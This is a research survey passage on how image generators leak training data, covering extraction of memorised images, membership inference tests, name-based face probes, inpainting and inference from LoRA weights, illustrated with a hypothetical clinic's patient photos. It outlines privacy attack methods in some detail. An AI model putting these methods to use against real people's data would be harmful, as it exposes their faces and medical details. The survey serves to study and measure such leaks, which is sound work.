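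Some copies are even harder to find. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", generated images that match a training image except in one part that varies, such as the pattern on a product. To find them, a tester must retrieve the matching training image and then mask the part that differs.

### The first extractions

Somepalli and colleagues compared ten ways of detecting copies and used them on several diffusion models. They trained models on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 CelebA faces and found that copying became rarer as the training set grew. About 1.9% of the pictures they generated with Stable Diffusion had a close match in the small part of the training data that they searched, so they thought the true rate was probably higher.

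A few weeks later, Nasr and colleagues extracted training images from a version of Stable Diffusion trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Each of the 500 started from different random noise and should have looked different, so if at least 10 were nearly identical, they treated the picture as probably memorised and compared it with the training data. They found 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15, and 109 when they judged by eye. They also extracted images from Google's Imagen, and the recovered pictures included photographs of individual people.

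The test found 94 copies using 350,000 captions, or about one in 3,700. This rate overstates the risk for a photograph that occurs only once in the training data, because the captions came from the images most likely to be reproduced. The test could also have missed copies that those captions did not prompt the model to produce.

The same researchers ran a more complete test on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 tiny training pictures of animals and vehicles. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the set, generated about a million pictures without prompts and compared them all with the training set. They recovered 1,280 of the training images, or 2.6%. In their experiments, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks.

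Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that even systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data still produced template verbatims. Text prompts also seemed to contribute to copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), Somepalli and colleagues reported that copying was common in models that take text prompts but often absent in models that don't.

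Patient scans are an exception. Dar and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained diffusion models that take no prompts on collections of medical scans. Their copy-detection network classed about 37% of the patient data as memorised and about 69% of the generated scans as copies. A scan has no face or name, but it can show a tumour or an implant, and a hospital that holds the original can match a copy to it. Scans of the same organ look much alike, so these percentages depend more on the detector's cut-off than they would for holiday photographs. They are still far higher than any rate found for Stable Diffusion, and a clinic training a model on a few thousand images is closer to this case than to Stable Diffusion.

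### Recovering pictures without prompts in 2026

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, searched for memorised pictures in a new way, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an empty prompt. They added noise to a picture up to a chosen level, had the model remove it, and repeated this with each result 10,000 times. At suitable noise levels, the picture kept changing for a while and then sometimes settled, with the same image returning for hundreds or thousands of rounds even though the noise almost destroyed it each time. They took this persistence as a sign of memorisation and checked the settled pictures with a reverse image search.

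The matches Sharma and Martiniani list are company logos, "image unavailable" notices, bags, and two furnished rooms that online shops use to display posters. In one run the furniture stayed the same while the artwork on the wall changed, which is partial memorisation in the strict sense. None of the listed matches is a person. Sharma and Martiniani give no total and say they don't know what fraction of the memorised pictures their method finds, so we cannot estimate a rate from the study.

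They also tested a few captions that earlier researchers had linked to memorised images, most of which included celebrities' names. They let the model settle on the memorised picture, then removed the caption and continued for 1,000 more rounds. The picture of Ann Graham Lotz and the one for a headline about the singer Prince each survived in four of five runs, but the one for a headline about the footballer Freddy Adu survived in none. A portrait can therefore remain stable in a model without the caption that first produced it. It is not yet known whether a stranger could find such a portrait without knowing the caption.

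The method needs no captions, training images or inspection of the weights, but the tester must be able to stop the noising process partway and restart the denoising from there. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this, but users of an ordinary online image service can't, because it returns only finished pictures.

In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a membership test to guide extraction. As the model generates a picture, the test estimates how much the unfinished result resembles something from the training set, and the method steers the picture to raise this estimate. They generated 131,072 pictures from each of several models without text prompts and counted the distinct training images among them. The guided method recovered 141 images from one CIFAR-10 model, while ordinary generation recovered at most 55. From a model trained on photographs of animal faces, the guided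 method recovered 123, compared with at most 27 for ordinary generation.

The most important result here is from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from Flickr. The guided method recovered 23 faces, while ordinary generation recovered at most four. But Mei and colleagues had found that pictures from this model rarely scored below 1.3 on the calibrated distance, so they raised the cut-off from 0.9 to 1.3 and checked the candidates by hand. At 1.3, a generated face needs to be only 35% closer to the training face than to its neighbours on average, instead of 55%. Applying the same cut-off and manual check to held-out faces would show how many of the 23 could be chance resemblances. The pictures were also only 64 pixels wide, too coarse to show a small mole.

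The standard version of the method in this study uses the model's internal calculations. A version that only queries the model still recovered 118 of the 141 CIFAR-10 images, but it needs the model's response to altered, half-finished pictures, which online services don't provide. The tester also needed the training set to confirm that an image was a copy. Without it, an outsider who ran the method on the clinic's generator could not tell real patients' faces from invented ones, unless a face search engine recognised them.

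For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mei and colleagues went back to using known captions. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 500 most duplicated training images and recovered 27 images. Ordinary generation recovered seven or fewer.

### Completing a picture from its beginning

Image autoregressive models, which produce a picture token by token, allow a different kind of extraction. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, tested models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They first gave each model complete training images and measured how many tokens it predicted correctly. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they kept the five images whose tokens the model predicted best. They then gave the model only the opening tokens of these 5,000 images and let it generate the rest.

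The largest model, VAR-d30, reproduced 698 of the images with a similarity of at least 0.75 on a copy-detection embedding. RAR-XXL reproduced 36 and MAR-H reproduced five, while smaller versions of the three reproduced none. No completion matched its original on every token, so requiring an exact match would have reduced all three counts to zero.

Some of the resemblance could come from the part of the picture that the tester supplied. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked for this by trying the method on ImageNet's validation images, which the developers had kept out of training, and it reproduced none of them. This control makes the count of 698 more convincing than most extraction counts. It still isn't comparable with the 94 from Stable Diffusion, because there the tester started from a caption alone, whereas someone using this method on a patient's photograph would already need to have part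 of it.

| Test | Model | What the tester needed | Images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | 94, or 109 by eye |
| Nasr and colleagues | 16 CIFAR-10 models | The training set, for comparison | 1,280 |
| Sharma and Martiniani | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Control over the noising and denoising steps | No total |
| Mei and colleagues | FFHQ face model | The model's internals, and the training set for comparison | 23, with a looser cut-off |
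| Mei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | The model's internals and the captions of 500 duplicated images | 27 |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | VAR-d30 | The training images, part of which the model received | 698 |

### Why a low error suggests that a photograph was used

A membership test on a diffusion model usually repeats a step from training. The tester adds a known amount of noise to a photograph, has the network predict the noise, and measures the squared error of the prediction.

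Training lowers this error on the training photographs. Most of the improvement carries over to other photographs because the network has learned what faces look like in general, but the rest comes from details of particular training photographs and does not. The error on a training photograph is therefore a little lower than it would have been if the developer had left that photograph out. Testers can't observe what it would have been, so they measure the errors on held-out photographs, choose a threshold that few of those errors fall below, and flag any photograph with an error below it as a suspected training photograph.

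The main difficulty is that the error also depends on the picture itself. It is low for a face in front of a white wall and high for a crowded waiting room, whether or not the developer used the picture. Suppose that the error averages 0.100 on the clinic's training photographs and 0.104 on held-out ones, and that the errors in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold that flags 1% of the held-out photographs would then flag only 1.4% of the training photographs. Better tests try to correct for the difficulty of the picture, for example by comparing the predictions the model makes with and without the caption.

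Researchers report how many training images a membership test finds at a low false positive rate, because an attacker who wants to be sure about somebody needs a test that rarely flags images outside the training set. An average measure such as AUC can hide how much tests differ in this respect. On one CIFAR-10 model, Mei and colleagues compared three tests with AUCs of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.92. When each test could wrongly flag only 1% of images outside the training set, the tests found 7%, 9% and 25% of the training images.

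### Autoregressive models against diffusion models

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran membership tests on 10,000 training images and 10,000 validation images from ImageNet. Autoregressive models output a probability for every token, so the researchers compared each image's probability when the model was given the correct category with its probability when the model was given no category. At a false positive rate of 1%, they identified 94.57% of VAR-d30's training images and 49.80% of RAR-XXL's. The best published test for diffusion models identified at most 6.38% of the training images of any diffusion model they compared.

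The gap doesn't extend to every autoregressive model. The rate was 3.05% for the smallest VAR model and 3.40% for MAR-H, which uses a small diffusion network to produce its tokens.

The gap could also be partly due to the use of different tests for the two designs, since a better test for diffusion models may still appear. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this by applying the same basic error test to both. It did better than chance on the autoregressive models but detected no leakage from the diffusion models. This supports a real difference between the designs, but a basic test can miss leakage, so the result is weak evidence of how much a diffusion model leaks.

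Suppose that the clinic's 5,000 patients live in a city of 500,000 people, and that an attacker has one photograph of each resident, including the one the clinic used for each patient. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags 4,950 residents who were never patients. With the VAR-d30 rate, it also flags about 4,730 patients, so roughly half of the people flagged are patients. With the diffusion rate, it flags about 320 patients, or 6% of everyone flagged. That is six times the patients' share of the city's population, but the attacker would still be wrong about most of the people flagged.

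Assuming that the attacker has the photographs is generous, because these tests check whether a particular image was used in training. A neighbour might have a holiday picture of a patient but not the image that the doctor took. Testing whether a model has learned a person's face from any photograph of them is a separate problem.

Kowalczuk and colleagues combined the membership scores of multiple images to test whether a model had trained on the whole set. The test needed only four images for VAR-d30, but at least 200 for the diffusion models. A handful of patients who suspected that the clinic had used their photographs might be able to show this together, even if none could alone.

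### Models fine-tuned on small private collections

A clinic would probably fine-tune a public model such as Stable Diffusion, which means continuing its training on the clinic's own pictures, rather than build a generator from scratch. Fine-tuning repeats the same few images many times, so membership tests tend to work better on fine-tuned models.

In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) test whether a photograph was used to fine-tune a model by examining only the model's finished pictures. The test relies on a flaw in how developers add noise during training. The noisiest version of a training picture should contain nothing of the original, but in Stable Diffusion it keeps about 7% of the original signal, and the model learns to use this remainder during fine-tuning. The researchers used the public model to turn a photograph into starting noise that still carried traces of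 it, gave that noise and the caption to the fine-tuned model, and measured how close the result was to the photograph. The match was closer for photographs used in fine-tuning than for others.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on four collections, each time training on about half of the images and holding out the rest for comparison. On MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions, with 2,500 images in each group, they identified 21.8% of the training images at a false positive rate of 1%. On the other three collections, they identified between 14% and 21.6%. All four detection rates are more than twice the best rate for diffusion models in the study by Kowalczuk and colleagues, though the models, images and tests all differed.

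When Lian and colleagues replaced the original captions with captions written by another model, the rate on MS-COCO fell from 21.8% to 5.6%. The clinic's captions might contain diagnoses, which an outsider usually wouldn't know. The tester must also be able to choose the starting noise, which common software for running these models allows but a simple website may not.

### High scores for the wrong reason

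A membership test can score well without detecting membership if the training and non-training images come from different sources. Lian and colleagues avoided this by splitting each collection into the two groups themselves. No such split exists for Stable Diffusion as its developers released it, so testers have to find non-training images elsewhere.

In *Synthetic and (Un)Secure* (2025), Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues examined the problem with pictures of vehicles. They replicated a test that can be run on any generator's output. The tester trains a classifier to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs that its developers did not use. If generated pictures carry traces of the training images, the classifier should also recognise the training images themselves. In the replication, the training images came from LAION and the unused photographs from MS-COCO.

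The classifier distinguished Stable Diffusion's pictures from MS-COCO photographs with 99.3% accuracy, but it was much worse at identifying training images. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, it found 2% of the training images in one set and 6% in another, whose captions were closer to those of the images outside the training data. Its overall accuracy on the second set was 75.6%, compared with about 72% for labelling every image as outside the training data. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers kept the version of the classifier that did best on the test images.

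Coscia and colleagues then trained a classifier directly on LAION and MS-COCO photographs and tested it on others from the same two collections. Its accuracy was 92.7% and its AUC was 0.97. They treat this as an attack by someone who already has some of the training images, and rate it a failure because it found only 20% of them at the low false positive rate. But the classifier never used Stable Diffusion, so its high AUC can only reflect differences between the collections. Any membership test that takes its training images from LAION and its non-training images from MS-COCO could reach a similar score on a generator that leaks nothing.

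When the two groups do come from the same source, membership tests usually give weak results on models trained on very large collections. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the tests to be of severely limited use on such models, for both text and images. One photograph among hundreds of millions has little effect on the weights unless it occurs many times. This is reassuring for most people in web collections, but a few portraits may still be memorised, and the same reasoning doesn't apply to a model trained on a clinic's 5,000 pictures.

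### Checking published pictures for improbable matches

A clinic that wants to publish 10,000 generated faces can compare them with its patients' photographs. The more faces it publishes, the closer the best match will be, even if the model copied nothing. *PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate how close a match must be to suggest copying.

They first measure the distance from every training picture to its nearest neighbour in the training set. From the smallest of these distances they estimate $\hat{G}(u)$, the probability that a new picture of the same kind would be farther than $u$ from every training picture. They use extreme value theory for this, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. If the generator has copied nothing and makes $M$ pictures that are as varied as real ones, the probability that the closest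 of them lies within $u$ of a training picture is

$$P = 1 - \hat{G}(u)^M.$$

Suppose a new face has a one in 100,000 chance of being as close to some patient as the clinic's best match. Among 10,000 faces, the chance of at least one such match is about 10%, so a single match could be chance. Ten matches at that distance would be practically impossible without copying. PRIVET makes the same calculation for the second closest face, the third and so on, which gives each generated picture its own score. It then repeats the comparison with held-out photographs, because a picture that is just as improbably close to people outside the training set is not evidence of a leak.

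Szatkownik and colleagues tested PRIVET by mixing distorted copies of CIFAR-10 training images into a set of generated ones. With no copies added, PRIVET estimated zero leaks for each of the four distortions they show. As they added copies, the estimate stayed close to the true number for half of the distortions. They also trained a diffusion model on 1,000 images and stopped while most of its output was still blurred. PRIVET detected an excess of close matches, and the researchers found memorised training images when they inspected these matches. A generator can therefore leak some people's pictures even when most of its output is poor.

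PRIVET's results for faces need some caution because its estimated probabilities fitted CelebA less well than most of the other data sets, particularly at the smallest distances, where a leak would show up. The results also depend on the embedding used to measure distance. For example, PRIVET cannot detect a leaked scar if the embedding does not capture scars. Szatkownik and colleagues therefore treat a suspicious score as evidence of leakage but do not take a good score as proof of privacy.

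### A single reproduced feature

All of these tests compare or score whole pictures, so, like the counterfactual radius, they are poor at detecting a mole. Suppose that one covers a thousandth of a portrait and differs from the surrounding skin by 0.5 on the pixel scale. Adding or removing it changes the picture by a distance of

$$\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.016,$$

which is about half the distance between the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz and its copy. An extraction test with a cut-off of 0.15 would therefore count a portrait as recovered whether or not the generator had kept the mole. A recovered picture is good evidence of what someone looks like, but not of every mark on their skin.

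The opposite error, missing information that was copied, matters more for privacy. In tests on genetic data, Szatkownik and colleagues replaced part of one person's record with the corresponding part of a training subject's. PRIVET identified the altered records well when at least a fifth of the record was copied, but a scar takes up a far smaller share of a photograph. If the clinic's generator put one patient's unusual scar on an invented face, the image would be about as far from her photograph as photographs of two different people are from each other, so neither an extraction test nor PRIVET would be likely to flag it. A membership test might show that the clinic had used her photograph, but not that the generator had retained the scar.

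## What can a model reveal about someone already known by name or in part?

A neighbour who knows a patient's name could attempt attribute inference by typing it into the clinic's image generator and looking at the skin of the face that appears. If the neighbour has a holiday photograph in which a scarf covers the patient's neck, they could have the generator fill in the covered part. The generator makes a picture for any request, so the picture alone does not show whether the skin in it is based on the patient's photographs in the training data.

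### Asking for a face by name

If a model has learned to connect a person's name with their face, anyone who knows the name can see roughly what the person looks like. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens and whether a tester can detect it without a photograph of the person.

Alper and colleagues collected the names and photographs of 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia. They sampled evenly across levels of fame, measured by page views on 1 January 2026, because most biographies there get few readers and a random sample would have contained hardly any celebrities. The most famous people in the set include Shakira, with roughly 100,000 views that day, and the least famous had about ten.

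Each real name has an altered name as a control, made by replacing each part of the real name with the most similarly spelled name starting with the same letter. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Idris Elba became Idrus Elga. None of the altered names matched anyone on the Wikipedia list of roughly 190,000 people. A model should therefore have no face stored for Jolie Fuster, so its images for that name show what it generates for an unfamiliar name.

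They prompted four models for "a picture of the person" followed by the name, and made four pictures per name. They then computed a face embedding for each picture, scaled to length 1, and compared it with the embedding of the Wikipedia photograph. The average is the reference similarity:

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot p + e_2 \cdot p + \dots + e_k \cdot p}{k}$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_k$ are the embeddings of the generated faces, $p$ is the embedding of the real photograph, and $k$ is 4. A high value means the model draws the real person. For the comedian Casey Wilson, the two Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) models scored above 0.37, while the two Flux models scored below 0.07 and drew a generic woman.

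### Two signs of a memorised face

Reference similarity requires a photograph of the person, which an auditor may not have and which a worried individual may not want to upload. Alper and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in the generated faces themselves. The first is dispersion, the amount by which faces generated from the same name differ from one another:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert^2$$

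where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the embeddings. If the model knows the person, it should draw the same face each time, and $\delta$ should be low. With four embeddings of length 1, the formula reduces to three quarters of one minus the average similarity between pairs of faces. Suppose that the four faces for one name have an average pairwise similarity of 0.6, and those for another name 0.2. Then

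$$\delta_1 = 0.75 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.30, \qquad \delta_2 = 0.75 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.60.$$

The first model output looks like four photographs of one person, and the second looks like photographs of four different people. For comparison, the altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 on SDXL-Base.

The second sign is centroid similarity. It compares the average face for a name, $\hat{e}$ (rescaled to length 1), with the average faces for all the other names, and keeps the highest similarity:

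$$s_{\text{cen}} = \max_{\hat{e}'} \; \hat{e} \cdot \hat{e}'$$

A model that hasn't learned what a named person looks like tends to generate a stock face that it also generates for other unfamiliar names. A name's centroid similarity is the highest similarity between its average generated face and the average faces for other names. If one name's average face has similarities of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.56 with those for three others, its centroid similarity is 0.56, and the face is probably invented. A memorised face should belong to one name only, so its centroid similarity should be lower.

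Alper and colleagues used both signs together to predict reference similarity, and reported R², the share of the variation between names that the prediction explains. They also measured how well the signs separate real names from altered ones, shown in the table as AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | R² for reference similarity | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
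| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, so the models responded to these real names much as they did to invented ones. This fits the view that the probes detect memorised faces. If they mainly detected the altered names' odd spelling, they would also have separated obscure names from their altered versions. Spelling may still have had a small effect, because on SDXL-Base the altered names had a slightly higher dispersion than random combinations of ordinary first names and surnames (0.58 against 0.55), which would make them a little too easy to tell from real names.

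Dispersion works less well on models that generate similar faces for everyone. SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell are distilled models, trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, and distillation tends to reduce variety. On Flux1-Schnell, dispersion alone gave an R² of 0.14, and adding centroid similarity raised it to 0.33. On SDXL-Base, dispersion alone gave 0.55, and adding centroid similarity improved it little.

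### Differences by race and gender

The probes predict reference similarity less well for some groups. On SDXL-Base, R² was 0.60 for White people and 0.39 for Black people. On Flux1-Dev, it was 0.44 for men and 0.15 for women, so a woman checking with these probes whether Flux1-Dev can draw her would get a much less reliable answer than a man would.

These figures don't show that the models memorise Black people or women less often. When Alper and colleagues measured how well the probes separate real names from altered ones, SDXL-Base had its highest AUC for Black people (0.96, against 0.86 for White people and 0.77 for Asian people). They cannot fully explain the reversal. The set includes only 73 Black people, so chance may have contributed. The altered names may also have contributed, because changing a few letters can change the ethnic group a name suggests, and the probes may pick up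 that difference.

Another likely cause is the face embedding, which is less accurate for some groups and affects both the probes and the score they are meant to predict. To check this, Alper and colleagues had online workers rate how much SDXL-Base's pictures of 100 celebrities resembled the real people. The ratings correlated with reference similarity at 0.74 for White people and 0.72 for Hispanic people, but only 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. The correlation was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. Any leakage test that relies on face embeddings may have the same fault, and could miss recognisable faces more often for Black people, Asian people and women.

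### A correct face from an unknown name

A face the model invents can still have the right ethnicity, sex and approximate age. Alper and colleagues show this by generating several faces for each of several names, such as Gertrude Schwartz and Mehmet Demir. They converted the faces into the internal codes of StyleGAN2, an older face generator, and averaged the codes for each name to get one typical face. The individual faces differed, but the typical face had a clear sex, race and age.

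The model learns these associations from captioned pictures of many people with the same name, such as Mehmet. Gertrude was a popular name a century ago, so many of the photographs with that name show old women. If a patient called Gertrude Schwartz is 84 and white, the model may well get both facts right without relying on any photograph of her. Retraining it without her pictures would change nothing, so by the counterfactual definition it has leaked nothing about her. It has applied a stereotype, which would give the wrong age for a Gertrude Schwartz of 25.

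An attribute can be the same in every picture without being memorised. Four pictures for "Gertrude Schwartz" may show four different old women because the model associates the name with old women. The same face recurring across the pictures suggests memorisation. An attacker could therefore use the dispersion of the faces to decide how far to trust an answer, and a tester can use it to sort correct answers into probable memories and probable stereotypes.

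Altered names are a poor control for an attribute such as ethnicity, because Alper and colleagues did not match them to the real names on ethnic association. A better control would be the names of people from the same population whose photographs were left out of training. Suppose the clinic's generator draws the right ethnicity for 81% of the names of patients in its training set and 79% of the names of patients left out. The names themselves explain almost all of the 81%, and the leakage is about two percentage points. For a scar or a rash, the baseline would be far lower because few names suggest one, so a correct image would be stronger evidence of memorization.

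### From public figures to private people

Models memorise public figures most easily, because the web has many photographs of them with their names in the captions. In *NAMESAKES*, the correlation between fame and reference similarity was between 0.36 and 0.53, depending on the model, so fame explains at most 28% of the variation in similarity. Some moderately obscure people were memorised, while some celebrities were not.

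The near-chance result for the least famous tenth is reassuring for private people. Everyone in that tenth has a Wikipedia page and a published portrait, so the likenesses of most private people should be even harder to generate from a name. Many private people also share their name with others, which mixes their photographs with those of strangers. But an average over a hundred or so names could hide a few exceptions, such as someone with a unique name whose captioned portrait appears on hundreds of pages. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024, but the probes need only finished pictures, so testers could run them on newer commercial services too.

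The probes would raise many false alarms if someone used them to search for memorised private people. At the standard cut-off on SDXL-Base, they found 73% of the real names, and 83% of the names they classed as real were real. Half of the names in the test were altered, so these figures imply that the probes wrongly flagged about 15% of the altered ones. At that rate, if a model had memorised one private person in a thousand, the probes would wrongly flag about 150 of every 1,000 names and correctly flag at most one.

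There is little direct evidence on people who aren't famous. One of the closest studies, *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models* (Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli, 2025), used staff portraits that two Danish universities publish on their websites. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,120 portraits from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and generated 2,500 headshots with it. They generated another 2,500 with a model fine-tuned on portraits from Aalborg University. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and applied it to real portraits to test whether it could identify those used to train the DTU model.

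The classifier distinguished the DTU training portraits from Aalborg portraits with an AUC of 0.86, but from held-out portraits of other DTU staff with an AUC of only 0.53. It had learned what DTU's portraits have in common, perhaps a background or a style of lighting, and could barely tell which staff the model had been trained on. The 0.86 also overstates how much the DTU model leaked, because the classifier still reached 0.66 when Holme and colleagues replaced that model's headshots with pictures from ordinary Stable Diffusion, which had not been fine-tuned.

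If the clinic's generator behaved in the same way, the neighbour could learn that a portrait looks as if it came from the clinic, but the portrait itself would already show that. However, the study does not prove that individuals are safe. Holme and colleagues used only finished pictures. Lian and colleagues could choose the starting noise, and they identified up to a fifth of the training images of fine-tuned models at a false positive rate of 1%. Neither study tested whether someone could learn a private person's attribute by entering their name.

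### Filling in the hidden part of a photograph

An attacker who has part of a picture can use inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing area so that it fits the rest. A diffusion model can do this without special training. At each denoising step, the software restores the known part of the picture, with noise added to match that step, and the model generates the rest.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the study that recovered training images from Stable Diffusion, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues also used inpainting to test whether diffusion models remember the hidden part. They took 100 of the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures and hid the left half of each. A model then completed each image 5,000 times. Most completions were plausible guesses, so the researchers needed a way to pick out those that might be memories. They measured the model's noise-prediction error on each completion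 and divided it by the error of a second model, which had not been trained on that image:

$$\text{score}(\hat{x}) = \frac{L_{\text{tested}}(\hat{x})}{L_{\text{second}}(\hat{x})}$$

A low score means that the tested model has a lower error on the completion than the second model does. Dividing by the second model's error corrects for completions that are easy for any model. Suppose a completion with a plain blue sky has an error of 0.02 on both models, and one with a particular bird has an error of 0.03 on the tested model and 0.05 on the second. The sky has the lower error, but it scores 1.0 and the bird scores 0.6, so the bird is more likely to have been memorized.

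For each image, Carlini and colleagues kept the ten completions that scored as most likely to be memorized and measured their distance from the original. Completions from models trained on the image were substantially closer to the original than those from models that had not been trained on it. In a more detailed example, they hid 60% of a picture of a bird. The score helped identify accurate completions only when the model had trained on the picture.

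This comparison is close to the counterfactual definition of leakage, because it holds the image fixed and changes only whether the model was trained on it. It shows that a model can hold information about the hidden part of a training image that a good guesser would not have. It is less clear whether the same is true of a scar under a scarf, because the images were 32 pixels wide and included no portraits, and the researchers measured distance over the whole image, a measure that a scar would hardly affect. The attacker also needs a second, comparable model and must be able to run both on noisy pictures.

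The neighbour's task is also harder because the holiday photograph of the patient in a scarf was never in the clinic's data, whereas Carlini and colleagues hid part of a training image. To fill in her neck correctly, the model would have to recognise her in a new picture and then reproduce a feature from a training image. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) addresses part of this problem by defining identity inference, in which the attacker has several photographs of a person and tries to find out whether the model was trained on any pictures of them. The neighbour would learn from a positive result that the woman was a patient, but not what her neck looks like.

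### Measuring copies of one region

Another way to narrow a leak toward a single attribute is to find which part of a picture the model has copied. Webster's template verbatims showed that a model can reproduce most of a training image and change the rest. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) proposed locating the copied region from a bright pattern in the model's attention, the internal weights that link areas of the picture to words in the prompt.

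In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguished memorisation of a picture's main subject from memorisation of its background. Their measure, FB-Mem, uses a segmentation model to outline the subject, or foreground, in both the generated picture and a training image. It then compares the full pictures, the foregrounds and the backgrounds separately, scoring their similarity in brightness, contrast and structure at several resolutions. FB-Mem classes a match between the full pictures as verbatim memorisation, a match between only the foregrounds as foreground memorisation, and a match between only the backgrounds as background memorisation.

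The distinction matters for privacy because the two kinds of partial copy reveal different things. If the clinic's generator puts an invented face in the real consulting room, the picture exposes little about any patient. But a picture of a real patient in front of an invented wall exposes her face and skin condition, and a comparison of the full pictures might miss the copy because the wall has changed.

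Di and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 captions that Webster had found to produce memorised images, and made five pictures from each. They compared every picture with all 498 memorised images still available, not just the one belonging to its caption. Many captions produced copies of several different training images. When 20 pictures were made per caption, a single caption could match up to 17 training images. The captions for a group of images matched by the same caption resembled one another, like those for a series of carpets from one manufacturer.

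The clinic's captions would also resemble one another, for example "woman, 52, rosacea, left profile". An attacker who entered one patient's caption might get a copy of another patient's photograph and attribute the scar in it to the wrong person. The model would still have leaked a real patient's scar.

Di and colleagues also tested whether existing repairs remove partial copies. These repairs change the model by switching off neurons that seem responsible for a memorised image, deleting some of the weights, or training the model further. Most of the repairs removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies and much of the background copying, but foreground copying persisted. In a portrait the foreground is the person, so a model that passes a test for near-copies after repair may still reproduce the person. Stable Diffusion 3 produced few copies of any kind from the same captions, but they point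 out that it may have memorised different images, which captions chosen for the older model would not bring up.

FB-Mem still gives one score for the whole foreground. The score can show that the generator copied a woman's head and shoulders, but not whether the copy includes the mole on her cheek.

### Models fine-tuned on one person

Leakage is most likely in a model that someone has fine-tuned on a few photographs of one person. People do this to make new pictures of themselves, a friend or a celebrity. *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the usual method, DreamBooth, which trains the model to connect the person with a made-up word in a caption such as "[v] person". Anyone who has the model and knows the word can then generate new pictures of that person, for example by asking for "[v] person on a beach".

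Most people share such a model as a small add-on file made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and learns a correction, which it stores as two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full correction would take a million numbers. With $B$ only eight columns wide and $A$ only eight rows high, it takes 16,000. Everything that the file adds to the public model comes from the photographs used in fine-tuning, so there is no large crowd of other people in which one person's features could get lost.

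A fine-tuned model file is an attractive target. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) considers an attacker who downloads a fine-tuned model from a sharing website, along with the public model it was based on, and uses both to recover the training images. Luo, Xu and colleagues found in *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models* that models adapted with LoRA on private data are vulnerable to membership inference.

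An attacker can also infer attributes from the file's weights without generating any pictures. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on each of the 10,177 celebrities in CelebA, using 21 pictures per person. They labelled each resulting file with its subject's 40 CelebA attributes and trained a neural network to predict the labels from the weights. On held-out files, the network's average AUC was 0.90.

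The main difficulty was that different files can contain the same correction. If one file has $B$ and $A$, and another has every number in $B$ doubled and every number in $A$ halved, the product $BA$ is identical but the stored numbers all differ. Han and colleagues therefore rewrote each correction in a standard form, as a sum of separate components ordered by strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

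Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of component $k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its output and input directions, and $r$ is the number of components, in this case eight. A simple neural network given the raw numbers had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. A tester who tried only that network would have concluded that the files were safe.

Han and colleagues also list the accuracy for some attributes, where the missing baseline makes a large difference. They predicted the "male" label correctly for 98% of the files. That is a real disclosure, because about 42% of CelebA's photographs have the label and always answering "no" would be right for only about 58%. They were right about "pale skin" for 99%, but only about 4% of the photographs have that label, so always answering "no" would be right about 96% of the time without reading any weights. For "big lips" the accuracy was 76%, about the same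 as always answering "no", so that result may show no leakage. These baselines are approximate because the share of people with a label can differ from the share of photographs.

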